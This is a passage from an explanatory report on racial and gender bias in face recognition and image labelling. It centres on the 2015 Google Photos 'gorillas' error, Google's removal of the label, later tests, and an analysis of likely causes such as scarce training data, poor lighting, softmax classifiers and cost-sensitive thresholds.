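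They trained the same matching algorithm separately on only Black people, on only White people, and on a balanced mix that also included Hispanic people. They also tested three commercial algorithms and two simple ones that compare patterns of light and dark without learning from any faces. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that each algorithm matched when its threshold accepted 0.1% of different-person pairs.

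| Algorithm | Black faces | White faces | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Black people only | 80.2% | 81.0% | 0.8 |
| Trained on a balanced mix | 78.4% | 83.0% | 4.6 |
| Trained on White people only | 75.4% | 84.5% | 9.1 |
| Untrained, local binary patterns | 65.3% | 70.5% | 5.2 |
| Untrained, Gabor features | 61.6% | 63.7% | 2.1 |

Training on Black faces instead of White faces reduced the false negative rate for Black people from 24.6% to 19.8% and raised it by 3.5 points for White people. Balanced training halved the gap that White-only training produced, but even the algorithm trained only on Black people was slightly less accurate on them than on White people. Scarce data therefore explained a large part of the difference in this experiment, but not all of it.

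The results from the untrained algorithms do not establish Klare and colleagues' conclusion that Black faces are inherently harder to recognise. Before comparing two faces, these algorithms aligned them using eye positions located by a commercial program. If that program was less accurate on Black faces, perhaps because of its own training data, its errors would have carried over into the comparison. The cameras may also have recorded less detail in darker skin. The results do show that these pictures posed a difficulty that more Black training faces did not remove.

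Oddly, the algorithm trained only on Hispanic people matched just 60.1% of the pairs of Hispanic faces, while the balanced algorithm matched 86.3%. Klare and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of examples, and conference slides by Klare, Klontz and colleagues (2012) list only 1,384 Hispanic people available for training. But the algorithms trained on about 8,000 Black or White people did equally badly on Hispanic faces, so a small training set cannot be the whole explanation.

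The gap between men and women is the clearest example of one that more data did not reduce. When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the algorithm matched 86.2% of the men's photo pairs and 73.0% of the women's. When it was trained only on women, the women's figure fell to 71.5%. Two photos of the same woman differed more than two photos of the same man, and Klare and colleagues suggested make-up as a possible reason.

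They advised training on evenly mixed data, or letting an operator choose an algorithm trained on the group of the person in the photograph. They expected other learning algorithms to respond similarly but tested only one.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Mug shots and studio portraits are expensive to collect and don't look much like everyday photographs, so by the mid-2000s researchers were taking pictures from the web instead. The best-known collection was Labeled Faces in the Wild, which Huang, Ramesh and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007 as a test for face matching. It contained 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people.

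Labeled Faces in the Wild began with news photographs and captions that Tamara Berg and others had gathered at Berkeley. Its creators ran a version of the Viola-Jones detector on every picture and removed by hand anything it had wrongly marked as a face. They then named each person using the caption, left out anyone they could not name, deleted duplicates, and cropped the pictures to a standard size.

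The manual check removed objects that the detector had mistaken for faces, but nobody added the faces it had missed. Huang and colleagues left these out because a matching program in a real product would also receive its faces from a detector. They acknowledged that the collection had few side views as a result, and that news photographs rarely show people in very poor light.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 faces in the news belong to group A and 100 to group B, and that the detector finds 95% of A's faces and 80% of B's. The collection then has 855 faces from A and 80 from B, so B's share falls only slightly, from 10% to 8.6%. The greater harm is that the 20 missing B faces are probably the hardest ones, such as those in dim light. A matching program could get an excellent score on the remaining faces, and the test would not show that it fails on the missing ones.

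The choice of news photographs probably affected the mix of people much more than the detector did. Hu Han and Anil Jain estimated in 2014 that the collection was 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) counted 1,140 pictures, 8.6% of the total, of just five famous people. In the same paper, also called *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, they wrote that the collection "closely approximates" the distribution of face images on the internet. Even if that was true, such a collection represents the people shown in newspapers and on websites, who differ as a group from the people who use cameras.

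If the test cases had this mix, a program with 97% accuracy could still have an error rate of 18% on people who are not White. The test is also easy. Its creators made each pair of different people by drawing two people at random. If 77.5% of the people are men, about 35% of these pairs consist of a man and a woman. Programs can often tell a man and a woman apart even if they can't distinguish between two people of the same sex and race, for whom false positives are most likely.

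The creators added a warning to the *Labeled Faces in the Wild* website after companies had been submitting their scores for years. They wrote that the collection has relatively few women, very few children and no babies, and that many ethnicities have "very minor representation or none at all". They also said that it is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups and that they had never meant it as a thorough check of commercial software.

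Larger training collections followed. CASIA-WebFace, from 2014, has 494,414 pictures of 10,575 people from the internet, and its creators encouraged researchers to train on it and report their results on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Researchers who did so trained and tested on people prominent enough to have many pictures online. Collections of objects, including ImageNet, also came from the web, and most of ImageNet's pictures were from a few rich countries.

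## The Google Photos error of 2015 and the removal of the label

In May 2015 Google released Google Photos, an app that stores people's pictures and sorts them by what they show. At the launch, executives demonstrated that it could recognise the Eiffel Tower or a particular breed of dog. Some weeks later, The New York Times (2015) reported that the app had mistaken dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and had labelled a picture of a skateboarder's bloody elbow "food". By then the app had also labelled photos of two Black people "gorillas".

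### The night of 28 June

Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, noticed the label on Sunday 28 June and posted a screenshot on Twitter with the comment "My friend's not a gorilla". He and the friend, a woman, are Black. The other labels in the screenshot, such as "airplanes", "skyscrapers" and "bikes", seemed right, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. In another tweet, Alciné asked what kind of sample images Google had collected to get this result.

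Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied within an hour and a half according to The New York Times, or after about two hours according to CBS News. He called the error "100% Not OK" and asked permission to examine Alciné's account data. A couple of hours later he wrote that a fix was on its way. The fix didn't work, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), and The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) mentions "a couple of unsuccessful attempts" to adjust the algorithm. Google then removed the label from the app and disabled searches for gorillas. Mashable's *Google Photos identified two black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that Alciné confirmed the label had gone from his app within 15 hours.

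A Google spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". News reports at the time, including CBC's *Google apologizes after app mistakenly labels black people 'gorillas'* (2015), described the label's removal as temporary. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) reported that Zunger promised longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

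PetaPixel's *Google Apologizes After Photos App Autotags Black People as ‘Gorillas’* (2015) reported that Zunger also described the error as "ordinary machine learning trouble" that the history of racism made particularly bad. In a tweet quoted in Forbes' *Google Photos Tags Two African-Americans As Gorillas Through Facial Recognition Software* (2015), he said the app had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals. Racist scholars of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries classed non-white people as closer to animals, while white people have no comparable history of being called seals to justify mistreating them. The same kind of technical mistake therefore does much more harm when it labels Black people as gorillas. An error rate that counts every wrong label equally does not reflect this difference in harm.

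### Where the accounts differ

News reports usually show Alciné's tweets with the date 29 June. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), a radio programme that interviewed him three months later, reports that he was half-watching the BET Awards on Sunday 28 June. Both dates can be right, because late evening in Brooklyn is already the next day in universal time. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 16* gives 3 June in one field and 29 June in another. The 3 June date is almost certainly a mistake, since the reports from that week all put the discovery at the end of the month.

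The accounts of how Alciné found the folder are harder to reconcile. In the WNYC version, a selfie from a friend appeared in the app, and Alciné scrolled through his own pictures until he reached a series of himself and a friend at a concert. Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?*, writes that a friend sent him a link to some snapshots she or he had posted. Alciné followed it and found a "gorillas" folder with more than 80 photos he had taken of a friend nearly a year earlier, at a concert in Brooklyn's Prospect Park. Yahoo's story of 29 June, which Christian Today's *Google Photos glitch tags African-Americans as 'gorillas'* summarises, mentions only one picture of Alciné and a friend, from 2013.

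Alciné's own tweets are the best evidence, because he wrote them that night with the pictures in front of him. In one, reproduced by Hype.my (2015), he said the only thing under the tag was "my friend and I". In another, he said it happened only with photos he had "with her", and that he had cut the results short because they were personal. So there were several photos, and he was in at least some of them. This matches WNYC's account, which is therefore the best supported. In that account, he was looking through his own collection on Sunday evening and found a series of pictures of himself and a friend at a concert. The BBC called them a couple, but he called her a friend in his tweets. The figure of 80 could still be right, since the screenshot left out some results, but it comes from an account published almost six years later. The year of the concert remains unclear.

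Eighty pictures of the same people at the same concert have much the same faces, clothes and light, so a classifier that gets one of them wrong will probably get many of the others wrong too. They are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread problem than 80 independent mistakes would be. Mashable knew of no other users with similar complaints, though people may have had the same experience without posting about it. The case shows that the error could happen, but not how often it happened to Black users or to anyone else.

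### What removal does

Label removal means stopping a product from ever showing a given label, whatever the underlying model predicts. It removes correct "gorilla" labels along with incorrect ones and does not change the classifier.

One milder option than removing the label was to raise the confidence score required to show it, though this would not stop wrong labels with high scores. Google later did this with the label "gun". In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, showed that Google's image-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun", and the same hand with a light overlay "tool". Google now shows "gun" only when the confidence score is high, according to *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, an article by Kayser-Bril for AlgorithmWatch.

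Zunger's idea of avoiding certain words in photos of people would have let the app go on labelling real gorillas, but it works only if the app detects that a person is in the photo. Zunger tweeted that Google's software had failed to recognise a face at all in some of the photos, and a filter that relied on finding one would have let the label through in those cases. Removing the label avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

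### The tests of 2018 and 2023

In January 2018 Wired published a test of Google Photos using more than 40,000 pictures of animals. The app correctly labelled pandas and poodles but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, according to The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018). Google confirmed that it had removed terms from searches and labels because of the 2015 error. Sources differ on when it blocked the terms for chimpanzees and monkeys. The Guardian treats the blocks on all three animals as part of the 2015 response, while DIY Photography's *There, I fixed it* dates those on "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" to some time later.

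The block applied to words more than to kinds of animal. Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier* reports that Wired could find some monkeys as long as it left the word "monkey" out of the search. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs, so users couldn't easily use search to check how the app handled pictures of Black people.

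Five years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (May 2023) described a much smaller test, in which reporters put 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects into photo products from Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. The table compares the results for Google Photos in the two tests.

| Search term | Wired, January 2018 | The New York Times, May 2023 |
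|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Gibbon | Found | Not reported |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

Google seems to have widened the block between the two tests. A Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, told the newspaper that Google had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. That makes a deliberate block much more likely than a failure to recognise the few orangutans likely to be among 44 mixed pictures. Lemurs are also primates, but they are more distantly related to people and look much less like them.

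Apple Photos gave nearly the same results. It found lemurs and most other animals but no apes or monkeys, and a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, so its reasons can only be inferred. Microsoft's OneDrive and Amazon Photos are of little use for comparison, because OneDrive found no animals of any kind, and Amazon Photos returned a range of primates for gorillas but was just as imprecise with other animals.

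In 2018, Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service that Google sells to businesses, still identified gorillas correctly. Google therefore had software that could recognise gorillas, and Google Photos returned nothing because of a product decision. This does not show that Google had solved the problem, because a model could label every gorilla correctly and still mislabel some people as gorillas. Testing for that error would require a large set of photos of Black people taken in many kinds of light, which Wired's animal pictures could not provide.

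Google Lens, an app that identifies things through a phone's camera, did not name gorillas in either test. When The New York Times showed it one in 2023, it returned "visual matches" without a name. The matches were photos of other gorillas, so the software could evidently group gorillas together.

The latest known test of how Google Photos handles primates is from 2023. Google has since changed the app's search considerably by adding Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models to answer questions in ordinary language. *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (Android Authority, 2026) reports a user's complaint that both Ask Photos and the older search returned nothing for "cannabis" or "marijuana", while "hemp" brought up the pictures. This suggests that Google Photos still blocks some search words, but the article does not mention apes or monkeys. *Google Photos users frustrated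 by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports that Google's support page warns that Ask Photos may give inaccurate results, so anyone who repeats the primate test will also need to check that the search works in general.

### Is removal a good answer?

Marconi defended the block by saying the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the error, agreed with removing the label, "at least for a while". She weighed how often someone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype, and pointed out that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion mistake will happen to somebody. Google forced Mitchell out in 2021, so she had no obvious reason to protect the company.

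Some invented numbers can illustrate her argument. Suppose users have 90,000 photos of gorillas and 300 million photos of Black people, and the app wrongly labels one in ten million of the photos of Black people as gorillas. Removing the label then loses 90,000 correct labels and prevents 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong label does more than 3,000 times as much harm as a missing one. That ratio isn't absurd, because someone who can't search for a gorilla has to scroll for a minute or two, while the 30 people find a racist insult in their own photo album, and the news about it may reach millions of others.

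It would also be hard to prove that the label was safe to restore. If a tester finds no errors in n independent pictures, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, the usual 95% upper limit. Showing that fewer than one photo in ten million is mislabeled would require testing about 30 million photos of Black people without a single error, and those photos would have to resemble the ones users take. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that training a system to correct all such errors might take thousands or millions of examples, and that companies would have to accept some mistakes.

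Critics object mainly that removing the label hides the underlying problem. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked how people could trust the software in other situations if companies did not solve such problems. He suspected that Google's and Apple's software could by then tell primates from people, but that the companies did not want to risk their reputations. The Markup, an investigative news site, wrote that Google had only "patched over the problem", and Gizmodo complained that companies fix the source of the outrage while keeping the system behind it secret. Google says that it has improved its technology and made its image collections more diverse, but users can't tell whether this worked as long as the label is missing. Alciné said in 2023 that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

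Removing the label is a reasonable way to protect users, but it doesn't show that the classifier has improved. Google can keep the label out of the app and still test the hidden classifier on a large, varied set of photos, then publish how often it mistakes people in each group for animals. That would answer most of Ordóñez's question without exposing any user to the insult.

Blocking a list of labels also protects people only from the words on that list. A model that misclassifies a person as an animal may have many other labels available, some almost as offensive, and other products may use a similar model without the same list.

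### Similar errors in other products

Google had a warning about a month before Alciné's tweet. In May 2015 the photo-sharing site Flickr, which Yahoo then owned, introduced automatic tagging, which tagged pictures of a Black man and a white woman "ape" and a photo of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". Flickr apparently stopped using the tag "ape", much as Google later removed the label "gorillas".

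Skin colour may not explain every such label, since Flickr also mislabelled a picture of a white woman. But two known pictures are too few to show whether Flickr made the mistake equally often for both groups.

In 2021, some Facebook users saw the prompt "Keep seeing videos about Primates?" below a video of Black men. According to Michigan Public (2021), Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, heard about the prompt from a friend and posted a screenshot, adding that the video was more than a year old. Facebook apologised. The prompt alone does not establish that the software misread the images, because a recommendation system can also use the text that accompanies a video or what its viewers watch next.

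Years after Google removed the label from Photos, a similar mistake appeared in another of its products. The Nest home-security camera used AI to judge whether a visitor was familiar, and in internal tests it mistook some Black people for animals. Google hurried to fix the problem before customers had access to the product, according to a person who worked there at the time and spoke to The New York Times. The account comes from this one anonymous source and includes no figures. If it is right, removing the label from Photos did not prevent the same kind of confusion in another product, but testing caught it before release. By contrast, two former employees told the newspaper that too few Google staff had tried the Photos feature before its launch in 2015.

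A Berlin lawyer told AlgorithmWatch that Apple's software on his iPhone 8 had labelled some pictures depicting Black people "Tier", the German word for animal. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said the same had happened to photos of her children, so the label was not confined to people with dark skin. Kayser-Bril then tested the software with a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters and a copy he had modified slightly to lighten their skin. The software labelled both versions "People", but only the darker one "Animal".

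Google's Cloud Vision similarly gave the label "Mammal" only to the darker version. With most of the other cartoon characters that Kayser-Bril tried, adding a dark overlay to the skin made the service label a person as an animal. A Google director called the result unacceptable and said that several teams were investigating, while Apple did not reply.

Because the two versions of each picture were otherwise almost identical, the change in skin tone very probably caused the change in label. None of the other cases allows that conclusion. But the test used only a few pictures, all of them drawings, and a flat dark overlay can also remove shading and outlines that a classifier relies on, so the size of the effect on real photographs is unknown. The test also does not show why the software responded to skin tone as it did. Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced training data, racist labels by the people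 who tagged the images, and models that engineers had not optimised for fairness, and he concludes that nobody can choose among these without an independent audit.

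## What caused the Google Photos error, and whether it was distribution shift

Google has not published error rates by group for the 2015 version of Photos, so nobody outside the company can directly test any explanation of the "gorillas" label. The evidence is a Google engineer's description of an earlier system, tweets from the night of the error, and later statements by people who worked on the product. Those people disagree about whether the training data included too few Black people, and some of the proposed causes have little to do with who appeared in that data.

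### How Google labelled personal photos

Google first let people search their own photos by content in May 2013, on its social network Google+. Google (2013) presented the feature as a way to let computers do the hard work. A month later, *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) explained how it worked. The system was a neural network, a classifier that passes a picture through many layers of simple calculations. It closely followed the network that Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had used to win the ImageNet image-recognition competition in October 2012. Google bought the rights to that technology and launched its own version little more than six months later.

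The engineers began with about 2,000 of the most popular Google+ Photos labels for things a person could recognise by sight. They used 5,000 training images per label, compared with 1,000 in the competition, so the full set would have held about ten million images. For the launch, they kept only the 1,100 most precise labels. Rosenberg's examples include polar bears, grizzly bears and hibiscus flowers, but not gorillas, and he does not mention a label for people.

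A label's precision is the share of pictures given that label that really show the thing, and it depends heavily on the mix of test pictures. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photos of gorillas and 1,000 of Black people, and the system labels 950 of the gorilla photos and one of the photos of Black people "gorilla". The label's precision is 950/951, or 99.9%, so the label would easily make the final list. If the same system is run on a family's collection of 10,000 photos of Black people and no gorillas, the same error rate produces ten "gorilla" labels, all of them wrong, and the precision is zero.

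Rosenberg acknowledged that the training images, which came from the web, did not look much like the personal photos the system would have to label. A web picture of a flower is often a carefully composed close-up, while in a personal photo the flower may be one of many things in an untidy scene. He reported that the network still worked well on personal photos, but gave no figures for particular groups of people or kinds of lighting.

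He also thought most of the mistakes were reasonable, because the network confused things that look alike. It mistook a donkey for a dog and a banana slug for a snake, whereas older systems had mistaken a tree for a dog. By that standard, confusing a person with another primate is also a reasonable mistake, though it does much more harm.

Google had two years to change the system before it released the Photos app, so Rosenberg's figures may not describe the model that made the error. They are still the best guide to its general design.

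### Too few photos of Black people

Two former employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times in 2023 that Google had not put enough photos of Black people in its training collection. They said this was why the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas. The neuroscientist and AI entrepreneur Vivienne Ming had suggested a similar cause in the week of the error. In the Wall Street Journal's *Google Mistakenly Tags Black People as 'Gorillas,' Showing Limits of Algorithms* (2015), she said that some systems perform poorly on non-white people because they were trained on internet images, which overwhelmingly show white people. Google's 2013 system was trained on web images.

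Yonatan Zunger, the Google executive who had answered Jacky Alciné's tweets, gave a different account in a later essay. According to participants in an online forum who quoted it, he wrote that the training data "included a wide range of people of all races and colors". He contrasted this with HP's webcams, whose developers, he said, had used only white faces. (HP did not disclose its training data.)

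Both accounts can be true, because a wide range of pictures can include few examples of some kinds. Suppose the system learned what people look like from 5,000 pictures, of which 5%, or 250, showed Black people. If 2% of those were taken in dim light, the system would have had five examples of a Black person in dim light. Zunger wrote that common standards for a good image still favour white faces, so web pictures of Black people may also have been worse on average.

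If having too few training pictures of Black people caused the error, the software should have mislabeled Black people as animals more often than white people photographed in the same light, and adding pictures of Black people should have narrowed the gap. Klare and colleagues' mug-shot experiments make this plausible, since their algorithm missed fewer matches for Black people when trained on Black faces instead of white ones. But most of the missed matches remained, and matching two faces is a different task from telling a person from an animal.

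The Wall Street Journal's article also suggested that more pictures of gorillas would help. If most of the gorillas in the training set appeared in daylight against green leaves, a classifier could learn little about which dark shapes are not gorillas. More varied pictures of gorillas might then correct the boundary between gorillas and people, even without more pictures of Black people.

Kayser-Bril also lists racist labels on the training images as a possible cause, and more data would not help with that. A system that collects training images from the web could, for example, pick up the label "gorilla" from a page that uses the word to insult a Black person. Google would then have had to find and remove the mislabelled pictures. No published evidence shows that this happened.

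The shortage of testers that the former employees also described can explain why Google missed the error, but not why the classifier made it. If the error was rare, a modest increase in testers would not have been enough to find it. Suppose one in 1,000 people with many photos of Black friends or relatives would have seen the label. A hundred such testers would have had about a 10% chance of finding it, and Google would have needed about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Running the classifier on a large collection of photos of Black people and searching the output for offensive words would have been much easier.

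### Dim light and hidden faces

Zunger's 2015 explanation was more about the pictures than the training set. Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015) reported that the software had trouble with the faces because they were partly obscured, and because different skin tones and lighting need different processing. Zunger also said the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs.

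If this account is right, errors should cluster in certain kinds of photos, and the same people should be labeled correctly in better ones. White people in difficult photos should also get wrong animal labels, though perhaps different ones.

Alciné's report fits the first prediction fairly well. The mislabelled photos came from one concert and involved one friend. WNYC reported that the app had correctly sorted photos from his brother's graduation, which presumably also included Black people. But a classifier can recognise a graduation from its caps and gowns without learning much about the faces. None of the accounts describes the light at the concert. If Alciné's only photos with this friend were from that evening, nobody can tell whether the classifier responded to the lighting, the friend's appearance or something else in the scene.

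Hidden faces may explain only part of the error. After Google's first attempt at a fix, Alciné found that a search for gorillas still returned two photos, according to the tweets in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*. Zunger replied that searches were mostly fixed but could still return photos in which the software had failed to recognise any face. This suggests that the fix suppressed the label wherever the software had found a face. If so, the software had labelled the other photos "gorillas" even though it had found faces in them. Hidden faces would then explain why the first fix failed on the last two photos, but not why the label appeared on the rest.

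Poor light could still have affected those other photos. Dark skin reflects less light, so it loses detail first when a scene is dim. Software may detect a face from a few coarse contrasts around the eyes, but a classifier needs finer detail to distinguish humans from gorillas. The lost detail would put Black people at a disadvantage even with a balanced training set, and a shortage of similar training pictures would make the disadvantage worse.

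Zunger gave no pictures or error rates to support his statement about dogs. If he was right, the system had a general problem telling people from animals, and the "gorilla" label was one result. The error rates could still have differed by race. His statement would be true even if the software labelled one white person in a million as a dog and one Black person in ten thousand as a gorilla.

### A list without "none of these"

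A classifier with a fixed list of labels can choose only from that list. Many networks convert their raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all labels:

probability of label k = e^(score of k) / Σ e^(score of j)

Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so some label has to come first even if none of them fits. Suppose a system has only three labels, gorilla, dog and car, and gives a picture the scores 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into a 94% probability of a gorilla. Another picture resembles none of the three, and its scores are −2, −5 and −6. Softmax again gives a 94% probability of a gorilla, because it depends only on the differences between the scores.

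An extra label for "none of these" with a fixed score of 0 would separate the two cases. The first picture would keep a 92% probability of a gorilla, and the second would fall to 12%. In practice, developers would have to train the extra label on examples, which are hard to choose because almost everything belongs in that category.

Rosenberg's description suggests how an unfamiliar picture can get a high score. The network's last layer effectively separates each label from the others with one flat boundary. A picture far on the gorilla side of that boundary scores highly as a gorilla, even if it is not close to any gorilla picture in the training set.

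Babak Hodjat, then chief scientist at Sentient Technologies, gave a similar explanation in the Wall Street Journal's article. He said that most systems make their best guess at a label even when they are unsure, and that developers need to train them to be more cautious in some settings. By contrast, Google's undated help page *Check image labels* tells the people who check its labels to choose "Skip" if they are not sure.

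Google Photos did not have to put a label on every picture, so its display threshold probably did some of the work of a "none of these" option. That would stop weak guesses, but not a confident wrong one. The fixed list also fails to explain why the people in the known photos were Black. It predicts strange labels on unfamiliar pictures of every kind, and the app did produce some, such as "food" for a bloody elbow. (OpenAI later found, when it tested its model CLIP with animal labels, that the choice of categories can affect how often people end up in the wrong ones.)

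### What a wrong label should cost

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that the problem was treating all mistakes as equally serious. Standard training penalises a classifier as much for confusing two breeds of dog as for calling a person a gorilla. Digital Trends found a camera and an airplane in the app's "cars" folder in 2015. Training with equal penalties would have done no more to prevent the "gorillas" label than to prevent those mistakes.

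Suppose a correct label brings a benefit B, a wrong one does harm C, and showing no label has a value of zero. If the label is correct with probability p, showing it is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. The app should therefore show the label only if

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is 99 times the good, the threshold is 0.99, and if it is 9,999 times the good, the threshold is 0.9999.

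One threshold per label is a crude rule, however, because the harm depends on what the picture shows. Calling a chimpanzee a gorilla does far less harm than calling a person one. Let B, the benefit of a correct label, be 1, the harm of mislabelling another animal also be 1, and the harm of mislabelling a person be 9,999. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a gorilla and a 0.1% probability of showing a person, with the remaining 9.9% on other animals. The expected harm of showing the label is 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 9,999, or about 10.1, compared with an expected benefit of 0.9, so the app should hide it. But if the probability of a person is only 0.001%, the expected harm falls to about 0.2 and the app should show the label, even though 0.9 is well below the single threshold of 0.9999.

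Russell's approach would require many such judgements. With 1,100 labels, there are 1,100 × 1,099, or about 1.2 million, ways to mistake one thing for another, and each could have its own penalty. Developers could simplify this by setting one high penalty for every confusion of a person with an animal, but they would first have to think of that kind of mistake.

The formula also assumes that p is the true probability, but the raw score of a network like Google's may be far from it. If the training set has as many pictures of gorillas as of people, the network learns to treat the two as equally common, though people are far more common in personal albums. Suppose the network puts the odds of a gorilla against a person at 99 to 1, and people appear in users' photos 10,000 times as often as gorillas. The correct odds are then 99 to 10,000, so a picture with a score of 99% has only about a 1%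 chance of showing a gorilla.

Developers can easily correct for this if they know how common each thing is. But for the corrected probability to pass 0.9999, the original odds would have to be about 100 million to one. Nobody could check that a network's scores are accurate at that level, so an app that treated the error as this harmful might show the label very rarely, which in practice is close to removing it, as Google did.

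### Costs during training or after it

Experiments on chest X-rays indicate that penalising the worst mistakes more heavily during training, as Russell's argument might suggest Google should have done, can make a classifier worse. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) trained a network to detect pneumonia in 112,120 images and varied how heavily the loss function penalised missed cases. When they set that penalty too high, the network's predictions became less informative. They concluded that weighting missed cases and false alarms nearly equally could be better even for someone who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

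In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using such a 99-to-1 ratio. They trained some networks with the weights, and trained others without them and adjusted the predictions afterwards. Then they scored both on the weighted loss, which the first group had been trained to minimise. For pneumonia, the networks with adjusted predictions had an average loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the others, and did better in all five runs. Adjusting afterwards also did better on a standard set of small, ordinary photographs when the weights favoured cats, with a loss of 0.024 compared with 0.033.

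Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn what the pictures show and then choose an answer, and heavy weights help it choose but make it learn less about the pictures. If the true probability of pneumonia is q and pneumonia cases count 99 times as much as others, the best weighted prediction is 99q / (99q + 1 − q). That is 92% for a patient whose q is 10%, and 99% for one whose q is 50%. The network gains little by learning to tell these two patients apart, because the best predictions for them are almost the same.

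The advantage was smaller when Autor and colleagues looked at final diagnoses instead of probabilities. For pneumonia, their measure of correct decisions rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but for two of the other conditions it did not change. They did not compare groups of patients, and they weighted whole categories rather than particular errors, such as labeling a person as a gorilla. Still, their results weaken the claim that treating all errors as equally bad in training was itself a mistake. Google could have trained the network that way and then accounted for how harmful each error was when deciding which labels to show.

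### Weighing the explanations

| Explanation | Who gives it | What it predicts | Public evidence from the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few photos of Black people | Two former employees | More errors on Black people in the same light, and fewer after adding pictures | The employees' statements, without figures |
| Hidden faces, contrast and lighting | Zunger | Errors cluster in difficult photos and affect people of all races | Photos from one concert, and Zunger's statement about dogs |
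| No "none of these" option | Hodjat, in part | Strange labels on any unfamiliar picture | Other strange labels, such as "food" for an elbow |
| Equal costs for all mistakes | Russell | No extra caution with offensive labels | The label appeared, and Google removed it only afterwards |
| Racist labels in the training data | Kayser-Bril, as a general possibility | Pictures of Black people among the training examples of gorillas | None |

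The two former employees had direct knowledge and nothing obvious to gain, but they spoke anonymously and eight years later. It is not known whether anyone at Google had tested their explanation by retraining the model. Zunger spoke under his own name within hours and had asked for access to Alciné's account, but he was also defending his employer, and his tweets described an investigation that had only just begun.

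Scarce data probably contributed to the error. The employees' account fits what Rosenberg wrote about web images, and experiments elsewhere have shown that the mix of training data can affect error rates. But scarce data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even a well-trained classifier makes some mistakes, and Google had nothing in place to stop this one from reaching a user. It is easier to establish that a safeguard was missing than that data was scarce, because the app showed the label on pictures of people and Google was able to block it within a day.

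Google could have separated the effects of training data and lighting with a fairly simple experiment, by photographing Black and white volunteers in both good and dim light and running the 2015 classifier on the pictures. A gap in error rates between the groups in good light would have been evidence against dim light as the main cause. Google could then have retrained the classifier with more pictures of Black people and measured the gap again. If it did this, it has not published the results.

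### Was it distribution shift?

Distribution shift probably played some part, but there is too little evidence to call the case a clear example of it. The case owes some of its prominence in AI safety to Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular book about getting machine learning systems to do what people want. Early in the book, Christian uses it as one of several examples of present-day failures, alongside a game-playing program with a faulty reward and face recognition that fails on minorities. In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he said he had suspected from the start that fairness research and AI safety research were part of the same project. About half of the people he spoke to at the time disagreed.

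Readers of the book can easily come away with a simpler account of the cause. One reviewer wrote in *Book Review* that the classifier made the error because its training data included so few Black people, and that the good solution was to add more. Even if this shortage caused the error, it does not establish that there was a distribution shift.

Suppose 5% of the people in the training pictures were Black, compared with 12% of the people in users' photos, and the pictures were otherwise alike. This would be a subpopulation shift. If the figure were 5% in both, there would be no shift, but the classifier would still have had few pictures of Black people to learn from. It would label the concert photos the same way in either case, so the errors would come from representation bias.

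If the 2015 system still used equal numbers of training images per label, gorillas were far more common in its training set than in personal photo albums. That would be another subpopulation shift, with the labels as the groups, and it is the one Rosenberg's figures support best. It would have made the network's scores for "gorilla" too high for personal photos unless Google corrected them, and Rosenberg does not mention a correction.

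Domain shift is also likely. Google trained the 2013 system on composed web images and used it on casual snapshots, and concert selfies differ more from typical web images than most snapshots do. Wired wrote in a 2018 report, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, that such software in general cannot easily go beyond its training. Rosenberg's finding that the network worked well on personal photos is only weak evidence against domain shift, because the network could do well on average across photos of flowers, cars and meals and still fail on people in the dark.

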